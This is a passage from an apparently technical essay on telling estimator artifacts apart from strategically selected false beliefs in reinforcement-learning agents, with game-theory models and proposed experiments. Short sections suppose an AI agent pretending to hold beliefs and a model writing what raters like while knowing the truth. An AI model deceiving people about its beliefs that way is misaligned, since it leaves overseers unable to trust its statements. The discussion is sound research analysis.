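If the rival stays at 4, the firm earns $(4+e)(4-e) = 16 - e^2$. For small $e$, the possible gain is roughly proportional to $e$, but the possible loss is only $e^2$. With $e = 0.1$, the firm gains 0.195 or loses 0.01, so the error raises expected profit if the rival recognises it more than about 5 per cent of the time. With $e = 2$, the firm gains 2 or loses 4, so the rival must recognise the error more than two thirds of the time. Heller and Winter use this reasoning to show that two firms with undistorted beliefs are vulnerable to a slightly mistaken competitor whenever the chance of recognition is above zero.

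They also calculate how large the error becomes. In one equilibrium, a firm has a fixed false belief about the output of a rival whose own beliefs are accurate, and the rival would notice a change in the firm's belief with probability $p$. In the units used here, the firm makes $12/(3-p)$ units and underestimates its rival's output by $6p/(3-p)$. The error is zero when $p = 0$, 1.2 units when $p = 0.5$ and 3 units when $p = 1$. An experimenter could test the prediction that the distortion grows as others become more able to detect it.

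### Which direction the error should take

Heller and Winter's theory covers two-player games in which each player may misperceive what the other is doing. A biased-belief function $\psi_i$ turns the opponent's real strategy $s_j$ into the strategy that player $i$ perceives, $\psi_i(s_j)$. A biased-belief equilibrium has two requirements:

1. Each player's strategy is a best reply to what it perceives, so $s_i^*$ maximises $\pi_i(s_i, \psi_i(s_j^*))$, where $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s payoff.
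2. Each belief function is a best reply to the other player's. If a player switched to a different function and both players adjusted, its real payoff $\pi_i(s_i, s_j)$ would be no higher in at least one plausible outcome.

The second requirement selects beliefs by their actual payoff after the opponent has responded, regardless of their accuracy.

The predicted direction of the error depends on how one player's best action changes with the other's. Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to do more when its opponent does more. Prices are an example, because a firm can charge more when its competitor does. Actions are strategic substitutes if a player wants to do less when its opponent does more, as with output in the Cournot market.

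In both cases, Heller and Winter predict wishful thinking, meaning that each player believes its opponent is acting at least as favourably towards it as the opponent really is. A firm that overestimates its competitor's price raises its own, and the competitor then raises its price too. In the Cournot market, a firm that underestimates its rival's output produces more, and the rival then produces less. Both false beliefs push the firm toward an action that draws a helpful response from its rival.

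The prediction reverses in games where one player wants to match its opponent and the other wants to offset it, such as a duopoly where one firm sets its price and the other sets its output. The player that wants to match benefits from pessimism because it does less, and its opponent compensates by doing more. The player that wants to offset also benefits, because pessimism leads it to do more and its opponent follows.

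One of Heller and Winter's pricing examples shows how a rival's response sustains a false belief. Two firms sell similar products at no production cost. If firm 1 charges $s_1$ and firm 2 charges $s_2$, firm 1 sells $(s_2 - s_1 + 1)/2$ units, as long as this is between 0 and 1. Firms with accurate beliefs both charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. But in one biased-belief equilibrium, each firm believes the other is charging 3, so each charges the best reply to that price, $(3+1)/2 = 2$, and earns 1.

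If one of these firms became accurate while the other kept charging 2, the accurate firm would lower its price to 1.5 and earn 1.125. The false belief therefore costs it 0.125 if its competitor's behaviour is fixed. But the competitor responds to price cuts, and its belief function exaggerates them. It perceives a price of 1.5 as 2 and a price of 1 as 1, and its best reply is always to match the real price. The two firms then undercut each other until both charge 1, and the newly accurate firm's profit falls from 1 to 0.5.

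*Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that estimate the effects of their own actions from data. In price competition, these firms do better if they underestimate how sensitive consumers are to price. The predicted bias is strongest with two competitors and weakens as their number grows. It disappears in a monopoly, where there is no competitor to influence, and with many small firms, where each has little influence on the others.

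These predictions have limits. A false belief can benefit its holder only if it changes behaviour, so Heller and Winter find that false beliefs can't change the outcome when a player has an action that is strictly best whatever its opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection remains the only outcome. They also assume that beliefs are monotone, which means that when an opponent does more, the player never perceives it as doing less. Without this assumption, or without their rule for excluding implausible outcomes, the theory allows almost any outcome in large classes of games. The theory also doesn't model how agents form their beliefs.

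The direction can also depend on what else the agent is learning. He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of their paper, examine firms that receive private information about demand. Some firms overestimate how closely their rivals' information resembles their own. When these firms are rare and the rest are accurate, they earn more than the accurate firms if they must learn from data how strongly the price responds to output, and less if they already know. A prediction about one belief can therefore be wrong if it ignores the agent's other beliefs.

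An estimate that responds to new data may still be strategically selected. Suppose the mistaken Cournot firm moves to a market where the intercept minus cost is 24. Because it re-estimates the intercept, it makes 12 units and earns 72, while two accurate firms would earn 64 each. A firm that kept both the slope of 0.5 and the old estimate of 7.5 would make only 2 units there and earn 22. He and Libgober prove that in some environments with several possible games, a wrong model that learns within its limits can beat the accurate model, although no fixed belief can.

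### Preferences, fakes and self-deception

These models of belief grew out of earlier work on preferences. In the "indirect evolutionary approach", agents act on what they want, but their success depends on a separate, objective payoff. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) matches agents at random to play a two-player game and varies how well they can observe each other's preferences. If agents observe each other's preferences perfectly, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't observe them, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the objective game, as it would be if agents pursued their real payoffs. Stability here means withstanding newcomers with any preferences, which is much harder than keeping out a single accurate firm.

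*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to players drawn from separate populations. A pure-strategy outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable when the chance of observing preferences is low enough. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) studies how selection can produce overconfidence, and its method also covers imperfect observation.

Results about preferences carry over to beliefs because a fixed belief about a game can produce the same behaviour as a preference. A firm might make 6 units because it misjudges the slope or because it likes being large. He and Libgober note that a model allowing only one belief is equivalent to a subjective preference. To attribute the behaviour to a false belief, an observer therefore needs separate evidence about what the agent estimates.

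If others reward an agent for holding a false belief, it may do even better by only pretending to hold it. A firm that pretended to have a slope belief of 0.5 would face a rival making 3 units, so it could make 4.5 and earn 20.25, compared with 18 for a firm that held the belief. Once pretending is common, rivals have less reason to cut output, and the belief loses its value for everyone. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), the abilities to detect preferences and to deceive others about them evolve together with the preferences. An AI agent's public statement of its belief is therefore a weak basis for selection unless others can verify the statement.

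*Coevolution of deception and preferences* also cites a result by Frenkel, Heller and Teper in which several biases survive even though no one can observe them, because each roughly compensates for the others' errors. For example, a guard might overestimate how often it will be attacked but underestimate the damage from each attack, and so spend the right amount on defence. Correcting only one error would make it worse off. Selection can keep both errors, but they are not strategically selected in the sense used here, because they would work just as well if other agents never reacted to them.

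In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed another way a false belief could benefit its holder. He argued that because deception is common among animals, selection should favour the ability to spot it. That should in turn favour some self-deception, which keeps a deceiver from showing signs that it knows the truth. Psychologists have since tested the idea in experiments on people.

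In the Cournot case, the rival correctly expects 6 units and responds sensibly. In Trivers's case, the other party ends up with a false belief too, and the deceiver's own error serves to make its report more convincing. His mechanism works only if knowing the truth would leave traces that others can detect. A language model that could state a falsehood just as convincingly while estimating the truth would gain nothing from believing the falsehood.

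### Which training processes could select false beliefs

None of these models describes AI training, so applying them to it is an inference. They assume that agents adapt to each other quickly while selection works slowly. He and Libgober, for example, hold the share of each type fixed until beliefs and behaviour have settled. To fit these assumptions, a training process would need to let other agents adapt to the learner before comparing payoffs to decide which learners to keep.

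Population-based training trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. A false belief that draws helpful responses could spread this way if the scores come from games among agents that have adapted to one another and can recognise each other, by a label or from earlier rounds. If the agents meet anonymously for one short game, they can't recognise each other, and agents with accurate beliefs should do at least as well as those with the false one.

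In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. An ordinary Q-learning update treats the opponent's current behaviour as part of the environment, so it doesn't credit an estimate for later changes the estimate causes in that behaviour. Selecting estimates for those effects would require a separate step, such as comparing whole training runs.

Whether a false belief helps also depends on the type of game. Heller and Winter prove that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every biased-belief equilibrium gives both players exactly their Nash equilibrium payoffs. A player getting less could switch to accurate beliefs and secure the Nash payoff, and since the total is constant, neither can get more. A false belief therefore has no lasting strategic benefit in self-play in chess, Go or two-player poker, although it might still help against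 opponents that haven't yet learned to respond well. There is more room for a lasting benefit in bargaining, pricing and other games where players' interests partly overlap.

Developers can also do the selecting when they choose among trained agents. Heller and Winter show that a weaker form of their equilibrium matches a game of delegation, in which accurate players each choose a biased agent to act for them and the agents can observe each other's biases. A company that tries several agents in a live market and keeps the most profitable one could unintentionally choose a biased agent in the same way, but only if the trial is long enough for competitors to notice and respond. If the company instead scores its agents on recorded data or against opponents that don't adapt, a false belief can't improve an agent's results by changing how others respond.

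In several common forms of training, no other agent responds to the learner's beliefs. A language model's beliefs can't change the fixed text it learns to predict, and a robot's beliefs can't change the fixed physics of a simulator it trains in alone. Either can still acquire false beliefs from its data or its learning rule, and a developer might keep a crude model because it takes little compute to run, but neither reason involves a strategic response.

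Training on human ratings is an intermediate case because the rater responds, but only to the answer. A model that knows the truth but writes what the rater likes therefore earns the same rating as one that believes what it writes. Ratings would favour the false belief only if it made the answer more convincing or easier to produce.

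## Testing with more data or a different estimator

In the first test, an experimenter gives the agent more data or a different estimator, keeps the payoffs and the other agents' policies fixed, and checks whether the distortion shrinks. An estimator artifact should shrink. A selected distortion may shrink too, but it should return once selection by payoff resumes.

### The procedure

The steps below are a proposal for agents that face other agents. Researchers have tried most of the parts, but in single-player games and simulations.

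1. Stop all learning. Save the agent's estimates, its policy and the policies of the other agents.
2. Have the saved agent play many complete games against the saved opponents. For each action it takes, record its estimate and the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually follow. The gap is the average estimate minus the average return.
3. Have the saved policies play more games, with some random actions mixed in, to produce data sets of increasing size. On each one, train several copies of the original estimator and several of an alternative, some from scratch and some from the saved estimates.
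4. Let each copy play against the saved opponents, for measurement only, and compute its gap. Plot the gap against the amount of data, with one curve per estimator.
5. Restart the original training and selection, with both estimators among the candidates and the other agents free to adapt as before. Then measure the gap again.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, spell out the subtraction in step 2. If game $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, the gap over $k$ complete games is

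$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\big[\,Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) - G_{i,t}\,\big]$$

where $G_{i,t}$ is the return that follows step $t$ of game $i$. The returns have to be on the scale that the agent trained on. Atari agents usually train on rewards cut to between −1 and 1, so Nagarajan and colleagues cut the rewards in the same way before adding them up.

The number of games limits how small a gap the experimenter can detect. If returns vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.06. That is precise enough to detect the guard's error of 1.5, but not an error of 0.05. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) used 1,000 runs to estimate the true value and averaged the agent's estimates over 10,000 states.

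### Why the policy has to be frozen

Suppose an experimenter gives the guard a double estimator without freezing the policies. The estimate for fighting drops to about 0, so the guard starts to retreat. Rivals notice and attack more often. The guard now collects data on retreats instead of fights, and its position earns 1 point instead of 2. If its estimates change, the cause could be the new estimator, the new data or the rivals' new behaviour. If the experimenter freezes the policies, both estimators learn from the same games and the rivals have nothing new to respond to.

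But freezing can also create errors. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari games. The active network in each pair chose the actions, and the passive network learned from the same data in the same order. The passive network generally played much worse. In about 12 of the games it strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training. A passive network can't correct an overestimate by acting on it and learning from the result.

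In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy's play still deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. Passive learners did better when the acting network took more random actions, which is why step 3 includes some. The experimenter should also compare the alternative estimator with passively trained copies of the original agent, rather than the agent itself, so that passive training affects both sides of the comparison.

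### Estimator swaps on Atari games

The best-known swap replaced the deep Q-network (DQN) with Double DQN. A DQN computes its targets from an older copy of itself, which it refreshes periodically. The older copy picks the next action and estimates its value. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy estimates its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained both versions on 49 games with the same settings, so the two differed only in how they computed targets.

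Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its returns than DQN's did, and its scores were generally higher. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, the median rose from 93.5 with DQN to 114.7 with Double DQN. When games began from positions that a human expert had reached, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN scored lower than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63 to 21.

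These games contain no other learning agents, so strategic selection can't explain the overestimates. The experiment therefore checks the test against an error that was an artifact, and that error shrank when the estimator changed. It was only a partial version of the test, because each agent learned from its own games and nobody froze the policies.

Double DQN removes only part of the bias. The older copy is just a delayed version of the current network, so their errors tend to be the same. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points. Their method, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two sets of estimates on different samples and uses each set to evaluate the actions selected with the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47.

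The new method also made half as many training updates, which alone could have slowed the build-up of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore doubled the number of updates in an 11-game comparison, and the method still overestimated less than Double DQN.

They also varied how independent the two sets of estimates were. In the standard version, the sets share most of a network. Giving each set its own network lowered the estimates further, often to below the true returns, and storing the training data separately lowered them again. This pattern is good evidence of an artifact, because in the theory of the double estimator the upward bias falls as the two sets' errors become less alike. But the version with separate networks and separate data played poorly, so an experimenter can't use the score to judge the gap between estimated and true returns.

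If the gap remains after swapping estimators, that counts against an artifact only if the two estimators make different errors. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a Double DQN-style target on simulated robots whose policy was a separate network. Because the policy changed slowly, the current and older value networks were so similar that the overestimation stayed about as large as before. Using two separately trained value networks reduced it but did not remove it.

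Some estimator swaps change more than one thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of using an older copy of the network from the effect of using different networks to pick an action and to value it. They ran 336 settings on each of 57 games, three times each. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so any larger estimate had to be wrong. Plain Q-learning, which uses no older copy, produced estimates above 100 in 61 per cent of runs. When the older copy picked the action and the current network valued it, this fell to 33 per cent. The two methods that took their values from the older copy were the most stable. The older copy and the split therefore both matter, and since both belong to the estimator, the error is an artifact whichever one is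 responsible.

### Why a gap that persists may still be an artifact

More data reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove other artifacts. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with showing that Q-values can diverge even if the agent samples every state and action often enough. Their example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The model estimates these values as $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is its only adjustable weight. When the agent moves from the first state to the second, the target for the first is $\gamma \cdot 2w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1.8w$, which is further from 0 than the current estimate of $w$. If the agent updates only the first state, with a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by 8 per cent each time. After 100 updates, it is about 2,200 times its starting size.

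More data of this kind make the error worse, but a small change to the model can remove it. In a 2018 study, van Hasselt and colleagues updated both states equally often, and the one-weight model still diverged. After they added one more adjustable number, the estimates rose at first and then settled at 0.

An estimator artifact can persist when data is added. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent's value estimates were enormous even though its returns were negative, and a larger set of recordings didn't help. The agent computed its targets from actions that the expert had never taken, so no outcome in the data could correct its guesses about them, and more recordings of the same expert didn't add those actions.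 Restricting the targets to actions that the data covered fixed the problem.

Switching to a double estimator can also introduce a persistent error. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that double Q-learning can settle at several wrong values. Their example has two states. In the first, an agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for the second state for a reward of 1. The second state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each update also adds a random error between −1 and 1.

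Suppose the agent values the first state at 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 = 100.26$, compared with 100 for leaving. The difference is small relative to the errors, so the agent ranks leaving higher 38 per cent of the time. The new value averages

$$0.62 \times 100.26 + 0.38 \times 100 = 100.16$$

which is where it started. There is another wrong fixed point at 101.16. The correct value of 110 is also a fixed point, because there the two options differ by 10 and the errors can't reverse their order. Lucky errors can free an agent from the wrong values, but slowly. In a simulation of 1,000 runs, nearly a third had not found the best policy after 200,000 updates.

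Copies of the same estimator can therefore end at different values on the same problem, so an experimenter needs several starting points. Measuring the gap in step 2 can also fail to reveal the error. Ren and colleagues prove that each of these fixed points equals the true value of a policy that picks actions at random with the matching probabilities, here 62 and 38 per cent, so an agent playing that policy would show no gap, although it could earn 110. Comparing the estimates with the returns of the best policy that any copy has found would expose the shortfall.

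A gap halfway through training may be temporary. In the 336-setting experiment, estimates often climbed past a million early in training and later fell back below 100.

### Why a gap that shrinks may still be strategically selected

More data can also correct a selected belief if the agent is still learning. The guard's false estimate of 1.5 lasts partly because rivals stay away, so the guard doesn't get the data that would correct it. To measure the gap, the experimenter has to stage some attacks, and if the guard learns from them, its estimate falls just as it would if the error were an estimator artifact.

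Changing the estimator can also remove a selected belief. The Cournot firm with the fixed slope of 0.5 could lose both its error and its advantage if it switched to a model that can learn the slope.

When developers have chosen among many trained agents, training new copies from scratch helps separate the two explanations. Suppose 100 guards learn from the same data, and 20 end up valuing fighting at 1.5 while the rest correctly value it at 0. The learning rule and the data then produce an average error of 0.3 without any selection. If all the guards that the developers kept value fighting at 1.5, selection accounts for the other 1.2.

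### How each result changes the odds

By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between the two explanations by how much more often it occurs under one than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{artifact} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{artifact})}{P(\text{selected})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{artifact})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{selected})}$$

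Nobody appears to have measured these rates for AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that more data shrink 70 per cent of artifacts and 40 per cent of selected distortions. Seeing a distortion shrink then multiplies the odds that it is an artifact by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$, and seeing it persist multiplies them by $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. Starting from even odds, the probability of an artifact rises to 64 per cent if the distortion shrinks and falls to 33 per cent if it persists, so neither result is conclusive.

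The evidence for an artifact is stronger if the gap follows a curve that the theory predicts in advance. In the ten-action example, the overestimate should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and a double estimator should show no gap at any sample size. A selected distortion would match both predictions only by coincidence. A persistent gap is stronger evidence of selection if it also survives changes to the mix of data, the learning rate and the model class.

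Step 5 can be more informative than either result. If the better estimator remains competitive once selection resumes and the gap stays closed, the false belief probably gave the agent no advantage. If the old estimator wins and the gap returns, selection becomes a more likely explanation, though not necessarily strategic selection. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, the version with separate networks and separate data overestimated less but played worse. A developer who kept the top scorer would have returned to a more biased estimator, even though the games had no other agent to respond to it.

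## Testing by changing the other agents

The second test keeps the agent's learning rule fixed and changes the other agents. In the simplest version, the experimenter trains the agent once with other agents present and once without them. If the distortion appears only when others are present, or grows with their number, this version classifies it as strategically selected, and otherwise as an artifact.

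This version gives wrong answers because other agents can make values harder to estimate even if they never respond to the agent's beliefs. The clearest evidence comes from teams of cooperating agents.

### Why larger teams can overestimate more

Suppose each agent in a team has 10 actions. A joint action consists of one action from each agent, so two agents have 100 joint actions and eight have 100 million. A learner that estimates the value of every joint action takes the largest estimate, and the largest of 100 million noisy estimates tends to be further above the true value than the largest of 100.

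Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, prove a limit on this error. If $N$ agents have $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each, and every joint action's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{overestimation} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln |\mathcal{A}|^N} = \sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The proof takes the worst case, in which all $M = |\mathcal{A}|^N$ joint actions are equally good. Let $Z_{\max}$ be the largest of the $M$ errors, measured in units of $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$, Jensen's inequality gives $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z_{\max}]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ_{\max}}]$. The right-hand side is at most the sum of $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ over all $M$ errors, which equals $M e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[Z_{\max}] \le \ln M / t + t/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln M}$.

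The bound grows with the square root of $N$, so quadrupling the number of agents doubles it. With 10 actions per agent and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 3.03 for two agents and 6.07 for eight.

An upper bound doesn't show how large the error really is, and the growth depends on what the errors are like. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, use an example in which the estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1 around a true value of 0.5. The largest can never exceed 1, so the overestimate soon stops growing. At the other extreme, some learners keep a separate estimate for each agent's own actions and add them up. Each agent then contributes its own overestimate, and the total grows in proportion to $N$. The average overestimates for 10 actions per agent are:

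| Type of error | 2 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a range of 1, independent for each joint action | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1, independent for each joint action | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1, independent for each agent's own actions, then added up | 3.1 | 12.3 |

The experimental evidence on team size is also mixed. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (*Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, 2019) tested MADDPG, a method in which each agent has its own policy network and a value network that sees everyone's actions during training. MADDPG overestimated on a navigation task, though not in every run. But they found no significant difference in relative overestimation when they varied the number of agents.

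A single agent's overestimate also grows with its number of options, as the earlier calculations showed. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), Q-learning's bias was higher with 80 options than with 20, while double Q-learning's estimates moved in the opposite direction. If a distortion grows with team size, the experimenter should therefore first check whether a single agent with the same number of options has it too.

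### Severe overestimation in QMIX

QMIX is a popular learning method for cooperating agents. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its actions, and a "mixing" network combines these values into one estimate for the team. The mixing weights can't be negative, so if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets its highest-valued joint action.

Pan and colleagues first trained a fast prey to avoid capture, then used QMIX to train three slower predators to surround it. QMIX's value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed, even though standard QMIX already uses the Double DQN target. Clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two estimates, slowed the growth of the individual agents' values, but the team estimate still exploded because the mixing weights kept rising.

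Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, explain how the weights feed the error. Suppose the team's target is too high by $\Delta$, and $w_i$ is the amount by which the team estimate rises when agent $i$'s value rises by 1. One update of the individual values with learning rate $\alpha$ then raises the team estimate by about

$$2\alpha\,\Delta\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2$$

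With three agents, a learning rate of 0.01 and weights of 1, the estimate takes on 6 per cent of the target's error. With weights of 5 it takes on 150 per cent, so it overshoots a target that was already too high, and the next target is even higher.

Several newer methods reduce the problem. Pan and colleagues penalised team estimates that differed from the rewards the team received, and replaced the maximum with a weighted average over joint actions close to the best one. In the pursuit task, this gave the smallest bias of the methods they compared. Yang and colleagues combined low estimates from a group of networks with a penalty on the mixing weights. They tested three particle tasks, including the pursuit, and four noisy battles from the video game StarCraft II. QMIX failed on all seven, and none of the earlier remedies they tried worked on every task, but the new method learned stably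 on all of them. In a battle of five marines against six, neither the low estimates nor the penalty was enough alone.

Li and colleagues also average over joint actions near the best one, but give more weight to those with similar effects. On MMM2, a hard StarCraft battle, their method won 75.6 per cent of games, compared with 38.3 per cent for QMIX, and its estimates were closer to the real returns on the maps where they checked. Leroy, Ernst and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier method in *QVMix and QVMix-Max*. It avoids taking a maximum by learning its targets from a separate estimate of how good each state is. It won 86.6 per cent of games on a map where QMIX won 40 per cent, and it did not overestimate on either of the two maps they examined. QMIX overestimated on both, including one where it won every game, so overestimation doesn't always make agents play badly.

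In the StarCraft battles, a fixed script controls the enemies, so they can't learn what the team believes or reward the team for believing it. The teammates do adapt to one another, but changing the target or restraining the mixing weights shrinks the overestimate, and shrinking it often improves play. This evidence suggests that the overestimate is an artifact, even though it would be classified as strategic under the simple test because it worsens in a team.

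### Opponents that change while the agent learns

The number of joint actions matters most when one learner assigns values to the choices of a whole team. An agent that assigns values only to its own actions, like the guard, has another problem because its opponents may be learning too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change when others update their policies, even if its own policy and the environment's rules stay the same. In *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022), two programs learning to route data through a network kept changing their choices in response to each other.

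Such changes can bias an estimate in one direction. Suppose rivals are getting better at fighting, so the true value of a fight falls by 0.01 each time the guard fights. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap between the guard's estimate and the truth, while the rivals' improvement widens it by 0.01. The two balance when the gap is $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$, so the guard's estimate stays 0.1 too high as long as the rivals keep improving. If the rivals were getting worse at the same rate, the estimate would stay 0.1 too low.

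This error is an artifact, since the rivals don't need to know anything about the guard's estimates to cause it. But it differs from sampling noise. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 would reduce the overestimate caused by noise but increase this lag from 0.1 to 1. The bound Li and colleagues prove doesn't cover the lag, because it assumes errors that average zero. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes more generally that changes caused by other learners follow the structure of their learning and don't resemble random noise.

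### The restated test

Other agents can distort an agent's beliefs in two ways. They can add noise, which here includes the extra joint actions they create and the drift in their behaviour. They can also observe the agent and respond to what it believes. Only these responses can produce a strategically selected distortion, so the experimenter should prevent them while keeping everything else the other agents contribute to the agent's data.

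To show that a belief was selected, a test must find that other agents respond to it and that their response benefits the holder. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study opponents who know that an agent uses Q-learning. They model the interaction as a game whose state includes the agent's Q-values, and work out how much the opponents can gain by manipulating the agent. These opponents respond to the agent's beliefs in order to exploit the agent, so their response is not evidence of selection.

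Three designs can separate noise from responses. They are proposals for testing AI beliefs, drawn from methods in other fields and common practice in reinforcement learning.

### A yoked control

In psychology, a yoked control pairs two subjects who receive the same events, but only one can influence them. In *Slow Breathing Can Be Operantly Conditioned in the Rat*, one rat could switch off a flashing light by breathing slowly. Its partner saw the light go on and off at the same times but had no control over it. *Generative models of living development* proposes a similar comparison for rats and their caretakers. The two rats should develop differently if the interaction matters, and alike if only the stimulation does.

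The experimenter trains one group of guards against live rivals and records every attack. A second group then trains from scratch against the recorded attacks, which arrive in the same order whatever these guards do. Each guard in the second group still chooses its own actions and receives its own rewards.

Let $p$ be the share of rounds with an attack. A guard that fights earns 2 points in each peaceful round and 0 in each attack, so it averages $2(1-p)$. A guard that retreats earns 1 point in each attack instead, so it averages $2(1-p) + p$. The accurate guard, which retreats, therefore leads by $p$ points in the yoked group, whereas the mistaken guard led by 1 against live rivals. If the false belief was strategically selected, choosing the top scorers in the yoked group should remove it. The error should be about the same in both groups if it was an artifact, because the recording preserves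 the rivals' noise and drift.

The experimenter should use recordings that include plenty of attacks, such as those from games against accurate guards. If the recording comes from a guard that rivals always avoided, $p$ is 0 and both kinds of guard earn 2 points, so nothing removes the false belief, even if it was originally selected. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a study of learning games, describes a related problem with people, where help tailored to one player may happen to suit the yoked partner as well.

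In longer games, recorded moves stop making sense once the yoked agent plays differently. A recorded chess reply, for instance, may no longer be legal. The experimenter can instead save the opponents' policies at many points during the original training and replay them in order. These saved opponents still react to moves, but they don't learn from the yoked agent. If they use labels to recognise agents, every agent must carry the same label.

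The experimenter should not replay the learner's actions and rewards, because learning passively from another agent's data creates its own errors. After long training in the Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, the active and passive networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

### Scripted opponents

The second design replaces the rivals with a fixed script. *ColosseumRL* (2019) used scripted opponents to check that a network could learn Tron, a four-player racing game, before it faced other learners. The scripted players moved forward if the path was clear and otherwise turned, but acted at random 5, 25 or 100 per cent of the time.

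The script used to test a belief should choose each action as often as the live rivals did in the same situation, regardless of which agent it faces. Matching only the overall frequency could change the noise. For example, the guard gets different data when all the attacks come at night than when the same number are spread over the day.

Unlike a yoked control, the script also removes drift. If a distortion persists in the yoked group but disappears against the script, changing opponents probably caused it. If it disappears in both, selection is a more likely cause.

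### Hiding the agent's type

In the third design, the rivals still learn and respond to moves, but they can't tell whether a guard is accurate or mistaken. The experimenter removes labels, shuffles opponents after every game and deletes the rivals' records of individual guards. Accurate and mistaken guards then face the same rate of attack, so the accurate ones score higher and a selected distortion should disappear.

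The experimenter can also reveal the guard's type in only some games. If rivals attack every guard they don't recognise, the earlier calculation implies that the guard's false belief should survive selection only when rivals recognise the guard more than half the time, whereas an artifact should have no such threshold.

Hiding the type can fail if rivals recognise the guard from its play. It can also change the guard's data, because a guard that rivals used to avoid will now face attacks, and these may correct an artifact too. To prevent this, the experimenter can give every group the same staged attacks that the guards learn from but that don't affect their scores.

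The predictions for all three designs are:

| Condition | Artifact of noisy estimates | Artifact of changing opponents | Strategically selected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoked control | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Disappears if the recording includes enough attacks |
| Scripted opponents | Stays about the same if the noise matches | Disappears | Disappears if the script attacks often enough |
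| Hidden type | Stays about the same if the data match | Stays if rivals keep changing as before | Disappears if rivals still attack |

The experimenter should compare accurate and mistaken agents in each condition. A fall in one agent's score is not enough to show that false beliefs were strategically selected, because accurate agents can also benefit from others' responses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a method in which agents account for how their actions will change their opponents' learning. A yoked control would remove that influence even if the agent had no false beliefs.

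A more biased agent can also win for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Ackermann and colleagues developed a version of MADDPG that uses the smaller of two value estimates and updates its policy less often. It did better than the original in most of their tasks, but lost to it in a game where a team has to keep changing a secret code before an opponent can read it. When they varied the update rate, slower updates made the team's messages easier to decode. The original's advantage may therefore have had nothing to do with overestimation.

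### Why the agents have to train again

Testing a finished guard against rivals that can't respond can show whether its false belief still earns more points, but not whether training would produce or keep that belief under the new condition. The guard has stopped learning, so it will still value fighting at 1.5 whether that number began as an artifact or survived because it earned more points.

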